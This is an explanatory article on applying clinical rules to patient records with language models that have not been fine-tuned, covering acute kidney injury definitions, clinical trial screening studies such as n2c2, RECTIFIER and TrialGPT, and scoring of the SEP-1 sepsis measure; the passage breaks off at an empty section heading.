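# Applying complex clinical rules to real patient records with language models that have not been fine-tuned

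## Clinical rules, patient records and models used without further training

A clinical rule is a set of written criteria for deciding whether a patient's case fits a category. Examples include the entry criteria for drug trials, health agencies' definitions of hospital-acquired infection, and cancer guidelines that tie treatments to stages of disease. To apply such a rule, someone has to read the patient's record and decide whether the case meets the criteria, which hospitals call chart review. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also read records and follow written instructions, so hospitals and researchers have begun to test whether a general model can do chart review without being trained on the task.

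### What a record contains and why people read it

An electronic patient record holds coded diagnoses, tables and free text. The coded diagnoses are entries from a standard list, usually the International Classification of Diseases, and exist mainly for billing. The tables hold dated laboratory results, drug orders and vital signs. The free text includes admission notes, daily progress notes, letters and discharge summaries. Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, point out that notes contain medical facts missing from the codes and tables. Codes often omit secondary diagnoses, and during a hospital stay they tend to lag behind the treatment.

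Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024), in *Call me Dr Ishmael*, counted the earlier notes available when patients arrived at two emergency departments of one US health system. The median rose from 5 notes and 1,735 words in 2006 to 359 notes and 58,662 words in 2022, when nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The full record is longer still, because the count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and anything written at other institutions.

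Institutions pay people to read patient records partly because regulators, insurers and rating organisations require the results. *The Volume and Cost of Quality Metric Reporting* (2023) estimated that Johns Hopkins Hospital spent 108,478 person-hours on 162 quality metrics in 2018, at a staff cost of about $5 million. The 26 metrics that required chart review cost about $33,900 each per year, compared with $1,900 for each of the four fully electronic ones. Chart review accounted for only part of the total, and metrics based on insurance claims cost slightly more each. Researchers also need chart review to confirm that the patients in a study have the disease in question. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, trained nurses took about 45 minutes to read each whole chart.

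### The four steps of applying a rule

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that often follows surgery. Its definition relies mostly on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. According to *Improving pediatric post-acute kidney injury care*, the 2012 guideline from the international body KDIGO requires one of three things: a creatinine rise of at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, a rise of at least 50% over baseline within seven days, or low urine output for more than six hours. Applying this definition to real records requires settling further details. In *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients*, Sato, Okada and colleagues (2026) used the average of outpatient results from 7 to 365 days before the operation as the baseline, and excluded patients with a kidney transplant and those already on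 dialysis.

This invented example uses a simplified rule that combines the two creatinine conditions with that baseline and those exclusions. A 70-year-old woman has a hip operation on 10 March. The laboratory table shows creatinine of 1.1 mg/dL on 9 March, 1.1 on 11 March and 1.3 on 13 March. Her notes include a letter from her family doctor with an outpatient result of 0.8 from 12 January, and a nurse has written "husband on dialysis". She meets the rule because 1.3 is about 1.6 times 0.8 and was measured three days after surgery. She qualifies only on that ratio, since her creatinine never rose by 0.3 within 48 hours. An error at any of the four steps would be enough for a model to miss her case.

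| Step | Correct handling | Possible error | Resulting verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the evidence | Locate the January letter | Search only the laboratory table | No injury: there is no valid baseline, and the rise in hospital is only 0.2 |
| Interpret it | The dialysis note concerns her husband | Take the patient to be on dialysis | Excluded |
| Check thresholds and time windows | Compare 1.3 with the outpatient 0.8 | Use the result from the day before surgery as baseline | No injury: the ratio is only 1.2 |
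| Combine conditions and exclusions | Either creatinine condition is enough | Require both | No injury |

Errors can also add false cases. If she had once received a kidney transplant, a reader who stopped after the arithmetic would have wrongly counted her as a case.

Trained people make such errors. In *Scalable and interpretable alternative to chart review for phenotype evaluation* (Ostropolets, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2023), clinicians decided whether patients had one of four diseases. Some missed early notes of asthma, which ruled out the lung disease in question, and wrongly counted the patient as a case. These notes were sometimes more than ten years old. Others, working from a summary of the record, saw that a patient had previously had pancreatitis caused by alcohol but did not infer that it explained the patient's diabetes, which they wrongly classified as type 1.

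The time-window step can change results substantially even when every record is read correctly. *Acute kidney injury—how does automated detection perform?* compared six ways of choosing the reference creatinine value. The number of patients with kidney injury ranged from 1,895 to 5,512 depending on the method.

### What earlier methods required

The easiest way to avoid reading charts is to rely on diagnosis codes, but this works only if a clinician recognised the condition and someone recorded it. Sato and colleagues studied 7,374 surgical patients, of whom 663 met the creatinine definition of kidney injury. Only 27 of those 663 had the code. They suggest that Japanese hospitals have no financial incentive to code the complication, and that doctors may leave it out when the kidneys recover before discharge. Japan looks like an extreme case. *Optimizing administrative datasets to examine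 acute kidney injury* summarises a review of older US and Canadian data, in which codes caught a median of 29% of true cases (range 15% to 81%).

Keyword rules search the notes for set phrases. According to Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction*, they work well where notes follow a rigid template but handle negation ("no sign of pneumonia"), uncertainty, the order of events and the writing habits of another hospital poorly. In *A Semiautomated Chart Review for Assessing the Development of Radiation Pneumonitis*, such a program processed the 1,413 documents of 50 patients in under five minutes, while manual review took 25 hours. However, it would have made manual review unnecessary for only 11 of the 50 patients. For the others, it marked sentences for a person to check.

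Rules written over codes and tables take a long time to build. *PHEONA* (2025) describes one for patients with acute respiratory failure that took 18 months to develop. About six of those months were spent manually reviewing concepts to decide which kinds of record entry were relevant.

Classifiers, statistical models that learn from notes people have already labelled, removed the need to write out every phrase. But each task required its own set of labelled notes and usually its own model, which is awkward when a rule changes. In 2026 KDIGO released a draft guideline for public review on its *Acute Kidney Injury* page. The draft revises the 2012 definition and adds biomarkers of kidney damage. A team with a classifier trained on the old definition would probably have to relabel its records.

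### Zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned use

In zero-shot use, the model receives instructions and the record, with no solved examples and no training on the task. Mukherjee and colleagues took this approach. For each note, they sent the model a separate prompt for each of 29 conditions, asking whether the patient had it. Few-shot use adds a handful of solved examples to the prompt but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Fine-tuning changes those weights through further training, usually on labelled examples of the task. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* compares all three on Spanish-language records from one hospital, with up to five examples per concept in the few-shot prompts and a training set labelled by clinicians for the fine-tuning.

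A "zero-shot" prompt contains no examples, but labelled data may still have shaped it. Developers often try a prompt on labelled records, look at the mistakes and rewrite it.

Hospitals now connect general models to live records. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,075 trained users and seven automated tasks at Stanford, including a screen for surgical infections. In *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced a link between its healthcare product and the record system Epic.

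### Four ways to supply medical knowledge

A general model has learned a good deal of medicine from its training text, but the version of a clinical rule it learned may be outdated or lack local details. Knowledge guidance means giving the model explicit medical knowledge when it does the task.

The simplest approach is to write the definition into the prompt. For the hip patient, the prompt would state both creatinine conditions, the baseline window and the exclusions. This gives the model the criteria and how they combine, but it still has to find the January letter by itself. When KDIGO changes its definition, someone only has to edit that paragraph of the prompt.

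If the rule or the record is too long for that, software can first select the relevant passages from a guideline or the patient's notes and give the model only those. This is called retrieval. If the search does not return the family doctor's letter, the model cannot use it. Developers sometimes combine retrieval with fine-tuning, and Patel, Khand and colleagues (2026) treat such hybrids as a separate approach in *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation*.

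A third option is to choose the relevant concepts in advance. Ostropolets and colleagues built KEEPER, which does this for coded data. For each disease, the user lists the relevant symptoms, tests, treatments, complications and competing diagnoses, and KEEPER pulls only those entries from the record and arranges them in the order of a clinical work-up. For appendicitis, the list includes abdominal pain, white-cell counts and appendectomy, as well as diverticulitis, which can look similar. KEEPER was designed for human readers, who needed on average 30 minutes instead of 67 to review 20 patients and agreed with each other more often. However, they could not see anything outside the selection, and one reader rejected a true case of appendicitis because the pathology report was not included.

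Executable rules take the most work away from the model. The model, or a database query, extracts the facts (creatinine 0.8 on 12 January, 1.3 on 13 March, no dialysis), and ordinary program code does the arithmetic, checks the dates and applies the exclusions. The code always gives the same answer for the same input, so a correctly written rule would not confuse "either" with "both". But the code has no protection against wrong facts, so if the model wrongly reports that the patient is on dialysis, the code will always exclude her.

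### Measuring accuracy

The usual measures are all calculated from four counts. The counts below are from Sato and colleagues, with the diagnosis code as the method being tested and the creatinine definition as the correct answer.

| | Kidney injury by creatinine | No kidney injury by creatinine |
|---|---|---|
| Code present | 27 | 8 |
| Code absent | 636 | 6,703 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a method finds. The codes found 27 of 663, or 4.1%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a method correctly rules out, which for the codes was 6,703 of 6,711, or 99.9%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are true cases, which was 27 of 35, or 77.1%. It is lower when a condition is rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, so it is low if either one is low.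 For the codes it was 7.7%.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, would hide the problem. The codes were right for 91.3% of patients, but answering "no" for everyone would have been right for 91.0%.

Some models return a score instead of a yes or no. For these, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect ranking gives 100%. The diagnosis code, treated as a score of one or zero, reaches about 52%. A high AUROC does not show how many cases a hospital would miss, because that depends on the cut-off the hospital chooses.

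Studies that cover many conditions also have to combine their F1 scores. Macro-F1 averages the scores, so a rare condition counts as much as a common one, while micro-F1 pools all the decisions and calculates a single score from them.

### The reference standard is a human judgement

Each of these measures needs a reference standard, a set of answers treated as correct. For most clinical rules, it comes from people reading charts, who often disagree. In a study by Ostropolets and colleagues, pairs of clinicians who reviewed the same 80 charts reached the same verdict on 76.3% of them. Two of the researchers set the reference standard by discussing each chart until they agreed, and individual clinicians' verdicts matched it 86.9% of the time. The clinicians had no detailed protocol, and an algorithm had already flagged every patient, so a stricter set-up might well produce better agreement.

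Agreement between reviewers also depends on what they are asked to find. *Intra-Rater and Inter-Rater Reliability of a Medical Record Abstraction Study* cites earlier work in which reviewers agreed more on numbers and demographic facts than on items that required interpretation. In *Improved accuracy of co-morbidity coding over time*, two nurses checked the same 50 charts for 30 conditions. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.04 to 1.00 across the conditions.

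When a model and the reference standard disagree, the model is not necessarily wrong. Experts can help resolve the disputed cases by reviewing them, and having two people label the same records at least shows how often labellers disagree. Mukherjee and colleagues used neither method. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other, with a senior radiologist checking samples, so there is no way to calculate how often a second reader would have disagreed.

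A computer-calculated reference standard still reflects human choices. Sato and colleagues had no data on urine output, so their table lists patients as healthy if urine output was the only sign of their kidney injury.

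## Screening patients for clinical trials

Before patients can join a clinical trial, a research coordinator has to check their records against its entry criteria. For a late-stage cancer trial, this can take almost an hour per patient. The largest public test of whether software can do this screening comes from the National NLP Clinical Challenges (n2c2), a series of competitions in processing medical text.

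### The 2018 n2c2 benchmark

The 2018 competition used the records of 288 patients from two Boston hospitals. All had diabetes, and most were at risk of heart disease. Competitors received 202 of the records with the correct answers attached, and the organisers scored their systems on the other 86. Tai and Tannier (2025) report in *Clinical trial cohort selection using Large Language Models on n2c2 Challenges* that each patient has roughly two to five notes, totalling about 2,700 words.

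No real trial recruited these patients. The organisers chose 13 criteria that many trials share or that relate to diabetes and heart disease. Some depend on a single laboratory result, such as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) between 6.5% and 9.5%. Some have a time window, such as a heart attack in the past six months. Others require judgement, such as whether a patient takes aspirin to prevent a heart attack or for another reason. A criterion usually counts as not met if the record contains no evidence for it. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records*, which describes one of the competing systems, lists two exceptions: patients are assumed to speak English and to make their own medical decisions unless the record shows otherwise.

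The criterion for advanced cardiovascular disease requires at least two of four conditions: taking two or more drugs for coronary disease, a past heart attack, current angina (chest pain from the heart), and past or present ischemia (too little blood reaching the heart muscle). For example, a patient's oldest note might mention a heart attack, while the newest lists aspirin and metoprolol and no chest pain. The heart attack meets one condition. The two drugs would meet another if both were prescribed for coronary disease, but doctors also prescribe metoprolol for high blood pressure alone. If that is why this patient takes it, the drug condition fails, and the verdict depends on whether the heart attack also counts as past ischemia. Ischemia causes heart attacks, but counting one event twice would mean that everyone with a past heart attack meets the criterion for advanced disease.

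Two medical experts labelled every patient on every criterion. Their agreement was modest (kappa 0.54), so some of the labels treated as correct are open to dispute.

### Zero-shot GPT-4 on the benchmark

Wornow, Lozano and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Shot Clinical Trial Patient Matching with LLMs*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the notes and a definition of each criterion, and asked for a short justification and a verdict. GPT-4 reached a macro-F1 of 0.81 and a micro-F1 of 0.93. The best system from 2018, which relied on hand-written rules, had scored 0.75 and 0.91. The older GPT-3.5 scored 0.59 and 0.80, and the open model Llama-2-70b scored 0.46 and 0.67. The micro-F1 scores look high partly because one answer is much more common than the other for most criteria, so guessing from how common each answer is gives 0.76.

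The competition calculates F1 separately for "met" and "not met" verdicts and averages the two, so rare verdicts weigh heavily in the macro-F1. No test patient had ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in the past year. The "met" score for that criterion is therefore zero, even though GPT-4 answered correctly for all 86 patients, and even a flawless system would have an overall macro-F1 of only about 0.96. GPT-4 got its other F1 score of zero because it missed all three patients who could not make their own medical decisions.

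GPT-4's results for each criterion imply 81 wrong verdicts out of 1,118. Half of them concern three criteria: abdominal surgery, aspirin and advanced cardiovascular disease. Of the 18 patients who did not meet the aspirin criterion, GPT-4 wrongly judged that 11 did. For advanced cardiovascular disease, it identified 41 of the 45 patients who met the criterion, and wrongly passed 7 of the 41 who did not.

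Two clinicians read 486 of GPT-4's justifications. They judged 89% fully correct when GPT-4's verdict matched the benchmark label, and 67% fully correct and another 8% partly correct when it did not. Either some labels are wrong or the criteria allow more than one reasonable answer. The actual errors often involved an outdated drug or laboratory value when several notes gave different ones.

Labelled records still shaped this zero-shot result. With the competition's brief definitions, GPT-4 scored only 0.75 and 0.85, below the rule-based system on micro-F1. Wornow and colleagues then looked at a few labelled training patients who did and did not meet each criterion, and rewrote the definitions to match how the experts had labelled them. The new definition of dietary supplements, for example, included instructions to be lenient and always count multivitamins and calcium carbonate. These changes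 raised the scores to 0.81 and 0.93, so GPT-4's lead over the rule-based system depended on them. The rewriting still took far less labelled data than building the earlier systems, which relied on manual analysis of all 202 training records, according to *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching*.

Adding one solved example to the prompt lowered GPT-4's macro-F1 by 0.05 and its micro-F1 by 0.03. The example made the prompt about two and a half times as long, and Wornow and colleagues suspect that the extra clinical text distracted the model from the note it had to judge. They tried only a simple version of one-example prompting, however. But Tai and Tannier found that small open models did best with several examples, chosen by trial and error.

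### One note or all notes, one criterion or all criteria

The software can put all of a patient's notes and every criterion in a single query, or it can split the work by note, by criterion or by both. Checking four notes against 13 criteria can therefore take from one query to 52. Wornow and colleagues ran all four versions with GPT-4 on the 86 test patients, at January 2024 prices.

| Notes per query | Criteria per query | Queries | Total cost | Macro-F1 | Micro-F1 |
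|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 86 | $75 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| One | All | 377 | $133 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| All | One | 1,118 | $781 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| One | One | 4,901 | $1,022 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

Asking about one criterion at a time is expensive because the model has to read the same notes 13 times. Giving the model one note at a time costs much less because it reads each note once and only the instructions repeat. This method had the best micro-F1, at about $1.55 per patient. Asking about one criterion at a time across all the notes had the best macro-F1 but cost nearly six times as much. It produced fewer false positives than the note-by-note method but missed more patients who met a criterion.

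If each query contains only one note, the software must also combine the verdicts on a patient's separate notes into one. Wornow and colleagues wrote a fixed rule for each criterion. The criterion for a past abdominal operation is met if the verdict on any note is "met". For a heart attack in the past six months, the software uses the most recent note within that period.

The team also tried retrieval, choosing passages by their similarity to the criterion. This beat the rule-based system on macro-F1 with a third to a half of the text, depending on the version, but never quite matched it on micro-F1. In the version that splits by note, retrieval could raise the cost, because it cut a note into several passages and sent the instructions again with each one.

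### Later scores on the same records

In *LLM-Match*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on labelled patient records and reported a macro-F1 of 0.86. They compared this with zero-shot GPT-4's score of 0.81, but GPT-4 had already scored 0.85 when asked about one criterion at a time. The two models' results may also come from different patients, because the paper's dataset table lists 202 patients, the size of the training set. The result suggests that fine-tuning can bring a small model up to GPT-4's level, which would help a hospital that cannot send records to an outside company. It does not show that a strong general model needs fine-tuning.

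Small models did much worse without fine-tuning. Tai and Tannier tried seven with examples in the prompt. The best, Vicuna-13B, had an F1 score of 0.80 on diabetes complications but only 0.47 on the HbA1c range, even though that criterion only requires finding a number and comparing it with two limits. They used only models they could run on their own computers because the data agreement forbids sharing the records with anyone else. This restriction also makes it harder to test commercial models on the benchmark.

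Another zero-shot test, *Utilizing Large Language Models for Enhanced Clinical Trial Matching*, reported that GPT-4 was 87% accurate and GPT-3.5 Turbo 81% when given expert-written guidance for each criterion. All these models are well behind those of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how a current model would perform.

### RECTIFIER: retrieval for a real trial

COPILOT-HF is a trial at Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that includes both hospitals that supplied the n2c2 records. It compares two kinds of remote care meant to get heart failure patients onto the recommended drugs. The trial has 6 inclusion and 17 exclusion criteria. Database queries can settle ten of these. The other 13 require reading notes: one inclusion criterion (symptomatic heart failure) and 12 exclusion criteria. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Enabled Generative Pre-Trained Transformer 4 (GPT-4)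 Performance* (Unlu, Shin and colleagues, 2024) describes RECTIFIER, a system built to assess those 13 criteria.

The average patient had 120 notes from the past two years, so sending GPT-4 everything would have been slow and expensive, and for some patients the notes would not have fitted into a prompt. RECTIFIER first cuts the notes into overlapping passages of up to about 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 words. A small model converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It does the same for the question. The software then picks the three passages closest to the question and sends them to GPT-4, which answers yes or no. (Other systems search for named entities, such as particular drugs or devices, instead of overall similarity.)

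With shorter passages, the system missed a valve replacement that would have shown severe valve disease. In another case, it missed that a patient had stopped taking a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, so it wrongly counted the patient as still taking it.

Nobody fine-tuned GPT-4 for this trial, but the team used far more labelled data than Wornow and colleagues did. They wrote and revised the questions on 100 patients, then tested the revisions and refined them further on another 282. They measured final accuracy on 1,894 other patients. An expert clinician, who could not see the earlier answers, set the reference standard, and the team compared both RECTIFIER and the trial's screening staff with it.

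| | RECTIFIER | Study staff |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy across the 13 questions | 97.9% to 100% | 91.7% to 100% |
| Accuracy on symptomatic heart failure | 97.9% | 91.7% |
| Sensitivity for overall eligibility | 92.3% | 90.1% |
| Specificity for overall eligibility | 93.9% | 83.6% |

RECTIFIER and the staff differed mainly in specificity. The clinician judged 347 patients ineligible. At these rates, RECTIFIER would have wrongly passed about 21 of them and the staff about 57. Each would have missed around a tenth of the eligible patients.

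*The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) puts RECTIFIER's running cost at about 11 cents per patient, compared with an estimated $34.75 for manual screening. The manual screening estimate comes from an older study of other trials, so the comparison is rough.

### The randomised trial of AI screening

After the comparison on past records, the same group tested RECTIFIER while COPILOT-HF was recruiting, and published the results in the medical journal *JAMA* in February 2025. They randomly assigned 4,476 patients to manual or AI-assisted screening. Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes the procedure. In the manual group, staff read the charts as usual. In the AI group, RECTIFIER screened the charts first, and staff briefly reviewed the charts of patients it had classified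 as eligible. Patient navigators, who didn't know which method had selected each person, then phoned the eligible patients and invited them to join.

HealthDay's *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* (2025) reports that AI-assisted screening found 458 eligible patients (20.4% of its group), while manual screening found 284 (12.7%) over the same period. The main outcome was the time it took to determine eligibility, and AI-assisted screening did so at about 1.8 times the rate of manual screening. In the AI group, 35 patients enrolled, compared with 19 in the manual group.

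Random assignment should have put about the same share of eligible patients in each group. The gap therefore means that staff in the manual group either overlooked eligible patients or did not get to their charts in time, and the totals don't show which. The extra patients seem to have been suitable, since 7.6% of those found eligible in the AI group enrolled, compared with 6.7% in the manual group, but these percentages are based on only 54 enrolments.

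Staff could remove an ineligible patient whom RECTIFIER had passed, but they did not review the charts it had rejected, so any eligible patient it wrongly ruled out would have stayed out. This may be acceptable for recruitment, because a trial needs enough suitable participants, not all of them. It would matter much more when counting hospital infections, where a missed case makes the infection rate wrong.

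The researchers found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between the patients enrolled through the two methods. Three of the researchers, including both senior authors, reported that they had recently acquired shares in the company AIwithCare.

### Cancer trials: staff with and without AI

In a randomised evaluation published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, Parikh and colleagues had staff review every chart, with or without AI help, whereas in the heart failure trial the AI system read the charts first and staff checked some of its conclusions. *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening* (2024), an interim report, describes the design. Two research coordinators read the records of patients with lung or colorectal cancer in blocks of 20, and random assignment determined whether they saw the AI system's annotations. They recorded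 13 items per chart, covering the type and stage of the cancer, earlier treatment, response to treatment and biomarkers (measurable features of a tumour, such as mutations, that determine which drugs may work). Two or three clinicians who did not know which method had produced the answers set the reference standard.

Parikh reports in *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* that the coordinators' answers matched the reference standard 76% of the time with AI help and 71% without it. The benefit was largest for biomarkers, where accuracy rose from 81% to 91%, but AI help made the coordinators less accurate on ECOG performance status, a scale of how well a cancer patient copes with daily life.

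Staff took about 37 minutes per chart with or without the AI system's help. Parikh attributes this to staff spending less time searching and more time checking the system's answers. The interim report, based on 74 of a planned 400 patients, had shown a saving of almost ten minutes per chart, but the full results showed none.

At the interim stage, the AI system alone was right 63.5% of the time, compared with 76.7% for coordinators working without it. This was probably not a test of a general model used zero-shot. In the interim report, the researchers describe algorithms that they "adapted" to the 13 items, combining deep learning with symbolic AI, which works through explicit rules, but they do not say whether the adaptation involved training on labelled charts. Neither the system's weak score nor the improvement in the coordinators' accuracy can therefore be used as evidence about zero-shot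 models. Mendel.ai funded the work but had no role in its design or analysis, according to Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials*.

The study is more useful as evidence about how well people check a model's answers. Coordinators who saw the system's answers did worse than those who didn't when the system was badly wrong. They also scored lower than the system alone when it was right but they distrusted it. A hospital can't assume that a reviewer will correct a model's wrong verdicts and keep the right ones.

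### Are real protocols harder than the benchmark?

Wornow and colleagues themselves call the n2c2 benchmark a significant simplification of real trial matching. It has no exclusion criteria, and its records are very short, at roughly 2,700 words per patient, compared with 120 notes in the heart failure study. *Implementation of a Cohort Retrieval System for Clinical Data Repositories* points out that the benchmark's structured data also appear as text inside the notes, so a system built for it may need changes before it works with a hospital's tables.

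Scoring each criterion separately also hides how errors add up. If a system judged 13 unrelated criteria with 93% accuracy each, it would get all 13 right for only 39% of patients. Many of these errors would not change the final decision, because a patient who truly fails one criterion is ineligible whatever the system concludes about the others. But the effect is visible in RECTIFIER's results, where accuracy was at least 97.9% on every question and sensitivity for overall eligibility was 92.3%.

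The benchmark is harder than a real trial in one respect, because its definitions are vague, while a sponsor's protocol usually spells out the details. GPT-4 gained more from clearer wording than from any change in how the team split up the queries. Wornow and colleagues expect that a hospital could use the protocol's text directly.

TrialGPT offers a more direct test because researchers have used it on both simplified cases and a real protocol. It has a language model judge each of a trial's criteria, then combines the verdicts into a score. In *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested it on short case descriptions, including some that experts had written as idealised medical records. The GPT-4 version judged individual criteria with 87.3% accuracy and cut screening time by 42.6% in a user study. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness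 in Clinical Trial Operations*, a 2026 review, cautions that nobody has yet shown that such gains carry over to routine work at trial sites.

Syed, Hamidi and colleagues (2026), in *Translating evidence into practice*, adapted TrialGPT to screen hospital progress notes for a trial in patients with psychosis related to Alzheimer's disease. They replaced GPT-4 with Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, which they ran on the hospital's computers without fine-tuning. Reviewers had judged 11 of 149 patients eligible. The system found 9 of them and wrongly marked 3 others as eligible, giving a sensitivity of 81.8% and a positive predictive value of 75%. With so few eligible patients, the true sensitivity could plausibly be from 52% to 95%.

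The system's false positives show the kind of difficulty that n2c2 leaves out. Two of the three patients had Lewy body disease, another form of dementia, which the system mistook for the Alzheimer's-related condition. The third had recently had a flare-up of heart disease, which the protocol excludes. Both patients the system missed had scores just below the cut-off.

Manual screening was no more reliable on this protocol. A trial screener reviewed 55 of the same patients, including all 11 who were eligible, and identified only 4 of those 11. In the cancer study, coordinators working without AI answered 71% of items correctly, while the heart failure trial's staff were at least 91.7% accurate on every question. Real protocols differ widely in difficulty, so a hospital would need to test a model on its own trial's criteria before relying on a score from the benchmark or another trial.

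## Scoring a hospital sepsis measure

Most of a trial's entry criteria concern facts about the patient. To score a hospital's care, a reviewer also has to work out when events happened and whether staff responded in time. The Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) is one of the most complex US measures of hospital care. Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. SEP-1 measures how often hospitals deliver a set of tests and treatments within fixed deadlines.

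The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal Medicare insurance programme, introduced the SEP-1 sepsis measure in 2015 and now ties hospital payments to it. Hospitals report a sample of about 20 cases a month. A reviewer called an abstractor works through a 63-step flowchart to classify each case as a pass, a fail or outside the measure. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) puts average compliance at about 49%. CMS's *Release of Specifications Manual for National Hospital Inpatient Quality Measures, Version 5.18* (2025) notes that SEP-1 is the only measure in the 2026 edition of its manual that still requires chart review.

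### Time zero and the deadlines

The deadlines run from "time zero", the moment when the record first meets the definition of severe sepsis. Rhee, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Variability in Determining Sepsis Time Zero and Bundle Compliance Rates*, list three conditions that must all appear within six hours of each other:

- a note of suspected or confirmed infection
- at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body: a temperature above 38.3°C or below 36.0°C, a heart rate above 90, a breathing rate above 20, or an abnormal white-cell count
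- at least one sign of organ failure, such as systolic blood pressure below 90, creatinine above 2.0 mg/dL, or lactate (which builds up when tissues get too little oxygen) above 2.0 mmol/L.

The conditions can appear in any order, and time zero is when the last one appears. A clinician's written diagnosis of severe sepsis also counts. Septic shock, the most dangerous form, has its own start time. A patient with severe sepsis meets the definition of septic shock if blood pressure stays low after fluids, if the first lactate result is at least 4, or if a clinician writes the diagnosis.

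Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, summarise the required care:

| Deadline | Required step | Patients who need it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | Lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics | Everyone with severe sepsis |
| 3 hours | 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight | Those with low blood pressure or lactate of at least 4 |
| 6 hours | Second lactate test | Those whose first result was above 2 |
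| 6 hours | Drugs to raise blood pressure | Those whose blood pressure stays low after fluids |
| 6 hours | Repeat examination of circulation | Those with septic shock |

SEP-1 is all-or-nothing, so one missed step fails the case.

### Exemptions that depend on wording

CMS tells abstractors to read the record at face value and make no inferences. CMS's training session *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2023) gives the example of a patient with a bilirubin of 2.4, above the limit of 2.0. A physician assistant has written that the patient's bilirubin normally runs high, but the result still counts as organ failure because the note does not include the abnormal number. In another example, an abnormal clotting result of 1.9 does not count because a nurse practitioner has recorded it together with the patient's last dose of warfarin, a drug that slows clotting.

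The fluid requirement has a similar exemption. Doctors may give less than 30 mL/kg, for instance because a patient's kidneys or heart could not cope with more. The smaller volume counts only if a clinician ordered it and both the volume and the reason are recorded in the same note or order. CMS's *Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock* (2025), a later training session, accepts chronic kidney disease as a reason, as well as a note that the patient's low blood pressure resolved after the smaller volume. It does not accept an order for 0 mL "due to overload", because 0 mL is not a volume that can be given.

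### One case, pass or fail

In this invented case, a man weighing 80 kg arrives at an emergency department.

| Time | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 14:00 | Temperature 38.7°C, heart rate 110 |
| 14:10 | Doctor's note: likely pneumonia |
| 14:30 and 14:45 | Blood pressure 84/50, then 86/52 |
| 14:50 | Blood drawn for lactate; result 2.8 |
| 15:00 | Blood cultures taken |
| 15:20 | Antibiotic started |
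| 15:30 to 16:30 | 1,000 mL of fluid given |
| 16:45 to 17:30 | Blood pressure normal |
| 18:00 | Second lactate test; result 1.6 |

Time zero is 14:30, when the first low blood pressure completes the three conditions. Staff took the lactate sample, drew the cultures and started the antibiotic well before 17:30, and the second lactate test came before 20:30. His blood pressure recovered and his first lactate was below 4, so the steps for septic shock do not apply. At 30 mL/kg, he should have received 2,400 mL of fluid, but he got 1,000 mL.

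If the order reads "limit to 1,000 mL due to chronic kidney disease", the target becomes 1,000 mL and the case passes. If the order gives only the volume, and the kidney disease is recorded in a separate note without the volume, the case fails even though the patient received the same care.

A mistake about time zero can also change the result from fail to pass. Suppose there was a valid reason for the smaller volume, but the antibiotic started at 18:00, half an hour late. An abstractor who overlooked the 14:10 note and dated the infection from another note at 16:00 would move time zero to 16:00 and wrongly pass the case.

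### Why abstractors disagree

Rhee and colleagues (2018) had three people at each of three hospitals score the same cases, 80 in all. One was the hospital's official abstractor and two were clinicians with an hour's training. All three agreed on time zero to within a minute in only 29 cases, and to within three hours in 54. The official abstractors passed 19 cases, while the strictest clinicians from each hospital together passed 9. Agreement on pass or fail was poor (kappa 0.39).

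The abstractors had to decide whether a doctor suspected infection and whether an organ problem was new or chronic. They also had to find the first mention of infection among dozens of notes, some copied from earlier ones. They did worst when sepsis began after admission, agreeing on time zero in 4 of 25 such cases. *Inter-Rater Agreement for Abstraction of the Early Management Bundle*, a larger study, compared local reviewers with expert reviewers. The two agreed on every element in 67% of cases and again disagreed most often about time zero.

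Even when a model agrees with an abstractor, both may therefore be wrong.

### The San Diego system

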